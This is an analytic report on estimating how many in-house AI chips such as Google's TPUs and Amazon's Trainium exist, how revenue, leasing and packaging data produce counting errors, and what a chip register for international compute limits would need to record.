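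Rental contracts can produce even larger errors. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's 600,000 rented TPUs would bring Google $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip. The figure is that high because the rent also covers years of electricity, buildings and maintenance. Dividing the $42 billion by $12,000 would give 3.5 million chips instead of 600,000. The rental contract, Broadcom's notes and Mizuho's forecast for 2027 all come to $42 billion, but they measure different things.

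### The same chip in two companies' revenue

Suppose Broadcom sells Google 100,000 Ironwood chips for $1.2 billion, or $12,000 each, and Google builds them into systems that it sells for $2.5 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Dividing either company's revenue by its own price per chip gives the correct count of 100,000. Adding the two counts gives 200,000 because it includes the same chips twice. Adding the revenues first and dividing the $3.7 billion total by Broadcom's chip price gives about 308,000.

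The way to avoid this is to count each TPU once, when a design partner ships it, and use later sales only to work out where it went:

Google's TPUs = all TPUs shipped − TPUs that Broadcom sold directly to others − TPUs that Google resold

Epoch AI cites forecasts of just over 4 million TPUs for 2026. If Broadcom delivers 600,000 of those to Anthropic and Google sells another 180,000 in systems, Google would keep about 3.2 million, or 80%.

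The two subtractions may overlap. Patel and colleagues describe Broadcom as the seller of Anthropic's racks, while IEEE ComSoc lists Anthropic as a customer for systems that Google sells. Anthropic could be buying from both. But if Google's 180,000 chips were already part of Anthropic's 600,000, Google would keep 3.4 million.

Leases also affect when suppliers record revenue. Accounting rules treat some leases as sales, and the supplier then records most of the revenue at delivery. With an ordinary rental, the supplier spreads the revenue over the term, so it would record only a fifth of the rent on a five-year lease in the first year. If Broadcom's lease to Anthropic is an ordinary rental, Broadcom's revenue will understate the number of chips it has recently delivered.

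### How Epoch AI assigns the chips

Epoch AI has separate datasets for chip owners and chip users. The owners dataset lists Google as the owner of every TPU made through 2025 and Amazon as the owner of every Trainium. In December 2025, Broadcom's executives discussed Anthropic's orders but did not mention deliveries, so Epoch AI assumed that few or no chips had been delivered. It expected Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026.

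That was in April, before the leases became public. Epoch AI will have to decide whether to count a TPU that AI XPV leases to Anthropic as Anthropic's. In a similar case, it assigns all the chips in Colossus 2, a large data centre in the Memphis area, to xAI, even though outside investors own part of the facility. Doing the same for Anthropic would show who controls the chips, but not who legally owns them.

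The users dataset instead assigns rented chips to the company that rents them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Its cloud suppliers owned nearly all of that capacity. Adding Google's total from the owners dataset to Anthropic's total from the users dataset would therefore count Anthropic's rented TPUs twice.

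Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's compute from electrical power. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and Epoch AI allowed for a large error because the memo came from a competitor. It assumed that Trainium2 used about half the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that TPUs and Nvidia GPUs used the rest, at 977. The method groups TPUs with GPUs, so it can't show how many TPUs Anthropic was using.

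For Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Epoch AI started from what Google owned:

- Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, including its Nvidia GPUs.
- About 69% of that was running, or 3.4 million H100e.
- DeepMind used about 46% of the running chips, or 1.6 million H100e.

The 46% is partly guesswork. Google's finance chief said that the company's cloud business used about half of its AI computing. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. The interval for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.6 million H100e, which is proportionally much wider than the interval for Google's whole fleet.

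Even who counts as a chip's user can depend on the definition. When Google's cloud serves Claude to Google's customers, Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts the chips as Anthropic's. Until 2026, Microsoft paid for the computing when it served OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI generally leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total.

Anthropic's million Ironwood TPUs show how far the two datasets can differ. Once all are running, they will provide 2.3 million H100e. The users dataset would list all of this compute under Anthropic. The owners dataset would list the 1.4 million H100e from rented chips under Google and the other 0.9 million under Anthropic or its lessors.

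### What outside sales reveal

A TPU that goes to Anthropic can appear in the accounts of Broadcom, Anthropic, Anthropic's lenders and the companies that run its sites. Anthropic's stock market filing in October 2026 made many of the contracts public. However, Rijo found that the price per pod of chips is blacked out, and that was the one number needed to calculate a chip count from the lease payments.

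Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. At $70,000 per chip, that would be enough to rent 1.7 million Ironwoods. But the money may also pay for newer TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or other cloud services, so 1.7 million is not an estimate of Anthropic's TPUs.

Comparing both sides' accounts of a deal is difficult. *Adding it Up* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business relationships. Both sides named each other in only four, with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Google was not among them. Companies also change how they refer to each other. Broadcom named Anthropic in an April filing but called it "a customer" in June, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing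 before the filing*. A reader who assumed these were different buyers could count one order twice.

Announcements of future capacity often leave unclear who will own the chips. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity" from 2027, which it could be renting, leasing or buying. Some of this capacity may be included in Morgan Stanley's 3.2 gigawatts for that year, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

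### Trainium may be next

Amazon is about a year and a half behind Google. In July 2026, Andy Jassy saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium outside Amazon's cloud (Chen, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, 2026). By October, Amazon planned to start in late 2027 (TechSpot, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*, 2026). It is already testing the chips in data centres it doesn't operate, and intends to sell complete systems rather than individual accelerators (EconoTimes, *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout*, 2026).

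Amazon has not announced a price, a customer or specifications, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026). Once Amazon starts selling Trainium systems, dividing its system revenue by SemiAnalysis's $4,000 cost for a Trainium2 would overstate the chip count even more than using the $12,000 price does for TPUs. If a Trainium system also sold for $25,000 per chip, the count would be more than six times too high. Until sales begin, it remains reasonable to assign nearly all Trainium chips to Amazon, apart from any it has sold and leased back.

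## How much of the world's AI compute is in-house, and how large is the error?

In-house chips, regardless of who holds them, made up about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. Google owned roughly 5 million of that, including its Nvidia GPUs, and Meta owned 2.3 million, not counting MTIA.

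Every such total should be cited with its publication date. On January 8, 2026, Epoch AI published its first world total, just over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The figure of 20 million followed in May. Both cover chips sold before 2026, so the difference comes from later data and revisions, not from sales in spring 2026.

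The TPU rows in Epoch AI's January sales table come to 3.1 million H100e up to November 2, 2025. If production continued at October's rate, the total reached about 3.65 million by the end of the year, or 73% of what Google owned. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips add 0.92 million, and its older chips add between 0.04 and 0.2 million. Together, these in-house chips come to about 4.7 million H100e, or 23% of the world total. Including the highest plausible figure for MTIA (0.53 million) and the 180,000 Trainium3 chips that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2025 would raise the share to 26%.

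Nvidia had over 60% of the total in the January data. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned about 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In-house chips therefore made up about a third of those five companies' compute.

### Bringing the totals up to September 2026

Newer releases give growth rates and quarterly shipments, which are enough to update the old totals. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. Designers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate, they would have sold 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million in the next three quarters, bringing the total to about 31 million at the end of June 2026 and 39 million at the end of September.

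The June figure agrees with Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The stock in mid-2025 was about 12 million, and 2.6 times that is 31 million. Both calculations use the same sales database, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic more than the data. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales grew only twofold a year, the September total would be 37 million.

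Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with 2 million H100e of computing power, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026). The number of chips rose about 65% from the second quarter and their computing power doubled, which implies roughly 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e in the second quarter. Adding the 0.84 million H100e estimated for the first quarter gives 3.8 million H100e in nine months, more than in the previous three years combined.

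| Computing power (H100e) | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20 million | about 39 million |
| TPUs | 3.65 million | about 7.5 million |
| Trainium and Inferentia | about 1 million | 1.6–2.2 million |
| Google's and Amazon's chips as a share of the total | 23% | about 24% |

The Amazon row assumes 310,000 new Trainium chips a quarter in 2026, all Trainium2 at the low end and all Trainium3 at the high end. The TPU figure depends on what "third quarter" means. If it means Broadcom's fiscal quarter, which ended on August 2, the total was about 6.9 million TPUs on that date. Google no longer owns all the TPUs in the total, because some of the 2026 chips belong to Anthropic or its lessors.

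In-house chips have a larger share of new sales than of the existing stock. TPUs were about 25% of the computing power sold in the third quarter, and adding Trainium probably brings the share to 30%. Tom's Hardware's similar figure of 27.8% for 2026 is not directly comparable because it counts servers, which differ greatly in computing power.

### How sales become a stock

Subtracting retired chips from these totals requires an assumption about how long chips last. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years. Testing both ends of that range requires sales by year. The January table, with Trainium2 corrected and 2025 adjusted to match the May total, gives sales of 0.3 million H100e in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023, 5.2 million in 2024 and 13.2 million in 2025. About two thirds of the stock was therefore less than a year old at the end of 2025,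 whereas an earlier Epoch AI estimate suggested half.

Assuming a six-year life, none of these chips had been retired by the end of 2025. A three-year life would remove the 2022 chips by then, lowering the total by 1.4%, and would remove about 1 million H100e, or 2.7%, by September 2026.

The effect on a count of chips is larger than the effect on total computing power. About 9% of the TPUs in the data were more than three years old in September 2026, but they provided less than 2% of the computing power.

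How much the assumed life matters depends on growth. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year, sales in any three-year period are *g*³ times those in the three years before. So

six-year stock = three-year stock × (1 + 1/*g*³).

| Yearly growth in sales | How much larger the stock is with a six-year life |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% |
| 2-fold | 13% |
| 1.5-fold | 30% |
| No growth | 100% |

If sales stayed at the level estimated for the third quarter of 2026, about 32 million H100e a year, the stock would eventually settle at 95 million H100e if chips last three years, or 190 million if they last six. The assumed chip life therefore hardly affects today's total but would eventually change it by a factor of two.

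The age at which owners retire chips depends partly on electricity use. A TPU v4 uses up to 340 watts and counts as 0.14 H100e, while an Ironwood uses up to 960 watts and counts as 2.33. Ironwood therefore provides about six times as much rated computing power per watt. A company with a full data centre gains a lot by replacing its v4s, but one with spare power can keep them running.

Assumptions about chip retirement can change greatly from year to year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners assumes that CoreWeave, a cloud company that mainly rents out Nvidia GPUs, retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023, but forecasts no retirements in 2026 because customers still want older GPUs.

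Very old TPUs would add little even if Google ran all of them at full load. Epoch AI's TPU data begin in late 2022, when production was about 0.02 million H100e a quarter. Three earlier years of production at that rate would add 0.25 million H100e, about 3% of the TPU total in September 2026.

Installation time makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operational at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. But the delay can start before a cloud company receives the chips, because Nvidia often records revenue when it delivers them to a server manufacturer. With a one-quarter delay, about 31 million of the 39 million H100e sold by September 2026 were running.

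### Two estimates with a common source

Averaging two estimates usually gives a better one, but the improvement depends on their sources. Suppose a revenue calculation gives 2.6 million TPUs for some year and a packaging calculation gives 3.0 million, each with a 90% interval of ±0.8 million. Their average is 2.8 million.

If the two errors are independent, one will often be high when the other is low. Averaging then divides the spread by the square root of two:

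0.8 million ÷ √2 = 0.57 million,

so the interval runs from 2.2 to 3.4 million.

Now suppose both calculations took the production mix from the same analyst, and that this source accounts for half the variance (the squared spread) of each. Each estimate then has a shared error of 0.57 million and a separate error of 0.57 million, since 0.57² + 0.57² = 0.8². Averaging reduces the separate error to 0.40 million but leaves the shared one as it was:

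√(0.57² + 0.40²) = 0.69 million.

The interval runs from 2.1 to 3.5 million. Adding the second estimate narrowed it by only 13%, compared with 29% if the two estimates had been independent. Even a hundred more estimates that relied on the same analyst would not bring the spread below ±0.57 million.

Most of Epoch AI's intervals span a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For intervals of that width, the same calculation applied to logarithms gives a factor of 1.33 for two independent estimates and 1.42 for two that share half their variance.

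Adding up quarters raises the same problem. Epoch AI's January table puts total v6e production for the first three quarters of 2025 at 1.66 million H100e. The range is 1.44 to 1.92 million if the quarterly errors are independent, and 1.28 to 2.10 million if all three estimates are too high or too low together. The wider range is closer to the truth because a mistake about Broadcom's margin would shift every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

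Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e installed at the end of 2025, then checked this using the ratio of computing power to electricity at another data centre, which gave 734,000. The estimates are only 6% apart, but they aren't independent, because both start from CoreWeave's disclosure of 850 megawatts. Even with this shared input, the second estimate falls outside the first's 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000, so that interval is probably too narrow.

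The close match between Epoch AI's Hopper count and Nvidia's disclosure is weaker evidence for Epoch AI's method than it looks, because the disclosure influenced the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), its researchers fixed a bug that had made GPU prices too high. The corrected model produced more Hopper GPUs than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions and ended up with almost the same count as before.

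Revenue and packaging counts of TPUs share more than one input:

| Input | Use in a revenue count | Use in a packaging count |
|---|---|---|
| Production mix | Average price of a TPU | TPUs per wafer |
| Customer share | Google's part of Broadcom's revenue | Google's part of Broadcom's wafers |
| TSMC's packaging allocations | Packaging cost per chip | Number of wafers |
| Die sizes and yields | Silicon cost per chip | Package size and number of failures |
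| Memory prices | Memory cost per chip | Number of chips that an HBM order can supply |
| Rated 8-bit speed | Conversion to H100e | Conversion to H100e |

An error in the production mix is the most troublesome because it biases both methods in the same direction, so their estimates could agree well and both be far too low. Someone who still assumed v5e after Google had switched to v6e would estimate only a third of the true computing power per dollar. They would also underestimate computing power per wafer, since Epoch AI's figures imply about 15 H100e of TPUs per CoWoS wafer in 2024 and about 31 in 2025.

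### The errors in order of size

The table ranks the main sources of error by their effect on the world total at the end of 2025. The price row uses Epoch AI's price range for the v6e, which provided most TPU computing power at the time.

| Source of error | Effect on the TPU total | Effect on the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery lag of one quarter | −23% | −20% |
| Production mix | about 36% | about 5% |
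| Rated against usable performance | +20% | +4% |
| Omitted chips | none | +4% |
| Price and margin | −18% to +21% | −3% to +4% |
| Customer share | −3% to −6% | about −1% |

The delivery lag ranks first among the errors only if the total is meant to count working chips, because it isn't an error in a count of chips sold.

Among the estimates themselves, the production mix had the largest effect, and its row gives the size of the January 2026 revision to the TPU estimate. The 4% for omitted chips covers the high estimate for MTIA and the forecast for Trainium3. Maia and the Chinese cloud companies' chips would add to it. A rough ceiling for omitted chips is 2.8 million H100e, or 14%, assuming all the HBM left over in 2025 went into chips like Ironwood.

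The gap between rated and usable performance depends on the workload. The 20% in the table comes from SemiAnalysis's estimate that TPUs sustain more of their peak speed than GPUs do. Epoch AI considers its H100e conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck.

For inference, the difference can be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its rated 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of that work as a year before, an improvement that an H100e total leaves out.

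For chips sold in 2026, uncertainty about TPUs' share of Broadcom's accelerator revenue has become a larger source of error than confusing v6e chips with Ironwoods, which changes the total by only about 13%. If that share could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, it alone leaves an uncertainty of 20% either way, or about 0.4 million H100e in the third quarter.

Price is the biggest source of possible error. If Broadcom charges about $5,100 for an Ironwood without memory, rather than $12,000, the estimate of TPUs shipped in the third quarter would rise from 800,000 to 1.9 million.

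Packaging evidence makes the 1.9 million figure unlikely. At 20 good Ironwoods per wafer, that many chips would need about 94,000 CoWoS wafers in one quarter, while JP Morgan expected Broadcom to get 230,000 for all of 2026. The published 800,000 chips would need only 40,000. The packaging estimate shares some inputs with the first method, but it still helps because the two possible prices give such different chip counts.

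### What cancels in the world total

Mistakes about who owns a chip don't change the world total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The upper figure is four times its median estimate of all the Nvidia computing power sold there officially since 2022. Including that amount greatly increases China's total but adds nothing to the world's, because Nvidia had already recorded the sales. Assigning Anthropic's TPUs to Google doesn't affect the world total either.

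Errors in counting different chip generations only partly cancel out. Compared with Nvidia's own figures through October 2025, Epoch AI counted 300,000 too many Hopper GPUs and 460,000 too few Blackwells. Its total was only 2% too low in number of chips but 7% too low in computing power, because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e. That shortfall is about 0.9 million H100e, nearly as much as all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide.

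Assigning spending to the wrong Broadcom customer also leaves an error in the world total. A billion dollars buys about 229,000 H100e of Google's v6e chips, but only about 61,000 H100e of Meta's MTIA 300s at $10,000 each. If Epoch AI counted some of Meta's spending as Google's, the world total would include that money but convert it to nearly four times as many H100e as it bought.

Omitted chips always make the total too low, while unrecorded retirements and installation delays always make the estimate of working stock too high. These errors can offset one another by chance, but adding more companies to the dataset does not average them out as it would independent errors.

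For the designers that Epoch AI covers, a 25% error in the TPU estimate and a 7% error in the Nvidia estimate would each equal about 0.9 million H100e. Together they would change the 2025 world total by about 6% if they were independent, or 9% if both were in the same direction. The in-house share is less certain than the total because most of it is TPUs. A 25% error in TPUs alone would put the share between 20% and 27%. The March 2026 correction to Trainium2 cut the estimated number of Trainium2 chips by 44%, but it cut the world's estimated computing power by less than 4%.

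## What would an official register need that outside estimates cannot supply?

An analyst can tolerate an error of 5% or 10% in the world's total AI computing power, but a government enforcing a limit on computing could not, because the uncounted chips might be the ones used to break the limit.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described such a limit in *d/acc* (2025). Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity more time to prepare for superintelligent AI. He would support this only if legal liability for AI's harms seemed too weak.

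In the more advanced version, manufacturers would add a trusted chip to industrial AI hardware. The hardware would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running, and at least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not shut down only one company's chips. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

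About 31 million H100e were running at the end of September 2026. A 90% cut would leave 3.1 million, and a 99% cut would leave 310,000. Meta's MTIA chips, which public datasets omit, may have provided up to 530,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Overlooking one company's in-house chips could therefore leave more computing power running than a 99% cut would allow in total.

The weekly signatures would control every chip with the lock, whether or not anyone had counted it. But the chips already in service have no lock, so governments would have to find them before switching them off.

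### Why inspectors need a list

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. AI chips would occasionally record a trace of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. In simplified form, if a forbidden training run uses a share *q* of the listed chips and each of them holds a trace, then

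chance of missing the run = (1 − *q*)ˢ,

where *s* is the number of chips inspected. For a run that uses 0.1% of the chips, inspectors need to examine about 2,300 to have a 90% chance of catching it. If the run uses only chips that are missing from the list, no sample will catch it, however large.

Shavit estimates that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it would take 232,000 chip inspections a year to catch any training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations within 30 days, with 90% probability. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Catching smaller runs would require far more inspections because they use fewer chips.

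The list has to hold three things about each chip that revenue and wafer estimates cannot provide:

- **Identity.** A permanent serial number lets an inspector confirm that a chip is the one drawn in the sample.
- **Location.** The inspector has to know which building to visit.
- **Custody.** A record of each handover shows who last held a chip that has gone missing.

Even a perfectly accurate estimate that Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs in a quarter would supply none of this.

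### What the proposals would register

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international register of new, cutting-edge chips destined for AI supercomputers. Manufacturers would put a physical identifier on each chip, and producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners also register where their chips are, and that a separate register cover data centres that use more than about 1 megawatt.

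Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of every chip cluster larger than 16 H100e, then update it at least every 90 days. Countries would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits.

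| Proposal | What it would register | Size limit |
|---|---|---|
| *d/acc* | Industrial AI hardware and its location | None given |
| Shavit | The owner of each specialised data-centre chip | Practical for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations or more |
| Sastry and colleagues | Transfers of new, cutting-edge chips | None given |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chips, their owners and locations; data centres | About 1 megawatt for data centres |
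| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of chips in each cluster | More than 16 H100e |

A limit set in megawatts allows more computing as chips improve. One megawatt runs about 1,000 H100s or, by Epoch AI's power estimate, about 600 Ironwoods, which provide as much computing power as 1,400 H100s.

Seven Ironwoods exceed the 16 H100e limit. Scher and colleagues chose it because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory also counts. Trainium2 has a lot of memory for its speed, so 14 chips exceed the memory limit, while it would take 25 to exceed the limit on computing power.

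A register of only new chips would leave out millions already in service. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. Nvidia holds those records for the GPUs it sells, whereas Google holds many of the records for older TPUs and also owns the chips.

### Where reports could come from

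A chip passes through several companies on its way to a data centre, and each could report to a register.

| Reporting point | What it normally records | Main legal authority | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design partner | Orders, shipments and customers | US for Broadcom and Marvell; Taiwan for Alchip and MediaTek | Chips that the hyperscaler orders directly |
| Foundry | Wafers made for each design, and test results | Taiwan for TSMC's plants there | Where the finished chips go |
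| Packager | Dies and memory received, packages finished, failures | The country where the plant stands | The final owner; chips that use other packaging |
| Hyperscaler | Serial number, location and condition of its equipment | US for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Anything it fails to declare |
| Data centre | Equipment on site and electricity use | The country where the site stands | Chips in storage or in transit |

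The foundry is the best place to establish a total. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and considers their output fairly straightforward to monitor. The packager is a better place to assign the permanent serial number, because some dies never become working accelerators.

Scher and colleagues would monitor every stage, starting with the production of logic dies and HBM. They expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. That test would miss accelerators built around SRAM, such as the companion chip in Amazon's Trainium3SR, so a register would need to define AI chips by what they can do.

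Most of the physical evidence is in Taiwan, whose unusual diplomatic position makes it hard to include in a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA inspections as a precedent. Taiwan accepts them under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

US export law also reaches far beyond American territory. Fudan University researchers describe General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone, anywhere, from dealing in a controlled chip they know is involved in a violation. This gives Washington a lot of influence over foreign foundries and packagers, but the rule only prohibits transactions. Requiring every plant to report every chip would need a separate rule or agreement.

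### A batch with 5,000 chips missing

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare factory output logs with shipping documents and deployment data from cloud companies. The invented example below applies this comparison to a quarter's production of an Ironwood-like chip with two compute dies.

| Report | Chips |
|---|---|
| Foundry: 210,000 good dies, at two per chip | 105,000 |
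| Less 4,000 dies still in storage | −2,000 |
| Less packages that failed | −2,500 |
| Less modules that failed final testing | −500 |
| **Expected and reported shipments from the design partner** | **100,000** |
| Hyperscaler: installed | 68,000 |
| Hyperscaler: in storage | 7,000 |
| Leasing company: installed | 20,000 |
| **Total declared by owners** | **95,000** |
| **Gap** | **5,000** |

The foundry's figures agree with the design partner's, so the 5,000-chip gap is between the partner's figures and the owners'. The partner ships about 7,700 chips a week, so the gap equals about four and a half days of deliveries. If the partner records chips when they leave its warehouse and the owners record them on arrival, chips in transit could account for the whole gap.

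Inspectors could not tell from totals alone whether the 5,000 missing chips were in transit or hidden. If the register recorded serial numbers, they could list the missing chips and check whether each one turned up the following week. They could also notice if an owner declared the same chip at two sites, which would make a real gap look smaller.

If the 5,000 Ironwoods never turned up, the gap would be serious, because they provide about 11,700 H100e, more than 700 times the limit in the MIRI draft. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, the chips could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in about a day. A 5% gap in the count of the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would be 40,000 chips, or about 100,000 H100e.

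*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to the accounting system for nuclear material. Finished chips are easier to account for because they can be counted, whereas uranium processed in bulk has to be measured, and measurement error means the records rarely balance exactly. A complete register should account for every finished chip. Before packaging, however, inspectors have to rely on the reported number of defective dies. If those reports are wrong, chips can disappear from the accounts before they have serial numbers, so inspectors would also need to check the scrap. The MIRI draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

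### Few owners, but few independent records

In-house chips have some advantages for a register because Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft account for most of those outside China and install them in very large data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100e, but expect clusters below 100 H100e to be much harder to find.

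Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors and smaller cloud companies, any of which might resell them. Until 2026, almost no TPUs or Trainium chips changed hands after reaching their first owner. Smugglers would also find these chips less attractive, because a buyer would need suitable software and networking equipment to use them.

An owner's count of its in-house chips is hard to check because few outsiders have records to compare it with. When Nvidia sells a chip, both Nvidia and the buyer have a record of the sale, but when Google moves a TPU between its own buildings, Google may have the only record.

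The MIRI draft's plan for finding existing chips relies heavily on sales records from manufacturers and distributors. It names Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei, several start-ups and the main server makers as sources of those records, but not Google, Amazon, Broadcom or Marvell. A search based on that list could miss many in-house chips, for which records from foundries and packagers matter more than sales records.

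Checking how a chip is used is harder too. Shavit's method relies on firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, to record traces of training. Shavit warns that a chipmaker could secretly help an owner disable the recording, and for a TPU in Google's own data centre, the chipmaker and the owner are the same company. Shavit suggests that designers use open-source security components that outsiders can examine, and reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt one called Caliptra. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips they examined matched the published design.

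A register would also have to keep up with the speed of installation. Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds in October 2026. If each chip required 14 days' notice, about 86,000 would be waiting at any moment. If the register were updated every 90 days, Amazon would install about 555,000 chips between updates. Automatic reporting from the company's inventory system could probably handle this, but inspectors would then need to check that system against the chips on site.

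The TPU sales and leases of 2026 give inspectors more outside records to check. These deals also make it easier to register a chip twice or not at all, so each entry would need separate fields for the legal owner, the site operator and the user.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both of its registers as feasible within a year, which seems plausible for the database itself. For in-house chips, though, the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems are probably harder than building the database, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, deliberately leaves them out.

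### The law in December 2026

No US law requires a serial-number register of in-house AI chips. The rules that come closest mostly exist to keep advanced chips out of China.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule for foundries and packagers. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor unless they can show otherwise, for example because an approved company designed it. Foundries therefore have a strong reason to find out whose designs they are making. But once a foundry knows that a design is Google's, the rule does not require anyone to record which data centre each chip goes to.

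An earlier American plan would have been much more useful for counting in-house chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for companies to report any very large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. Because the requirement covered clusters a company simply possessed, it would have applied to chips that were never sold. BIS proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the rules never took effect.

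Even that plan would have been far less complete than the MIRI register. Its initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit precision (22,000 Ironwoods). It also would have recorded only a cluster's total computing power, without listing individual chips.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, company attestations and signals sent by the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them.

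The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

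The Chip Security Act would still leave out most in-house chips. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It could apply to TPUs that Google sends to its own data centres abroad, even without a sale, but not to those it installs in Iowa or Ohio. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the Act's requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits might give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

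The bill would not create Buterin's pause mechanism either. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, notes in *The Chip Security Act* that nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a kill switch.

Some methods for verifying chip exports could later help a wider register. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where a chip is, who uses it and what for, and consider which of these checks BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out. They cover only methods that could be ready in about a year, and suggest that these could also help monitor international AI agreements.

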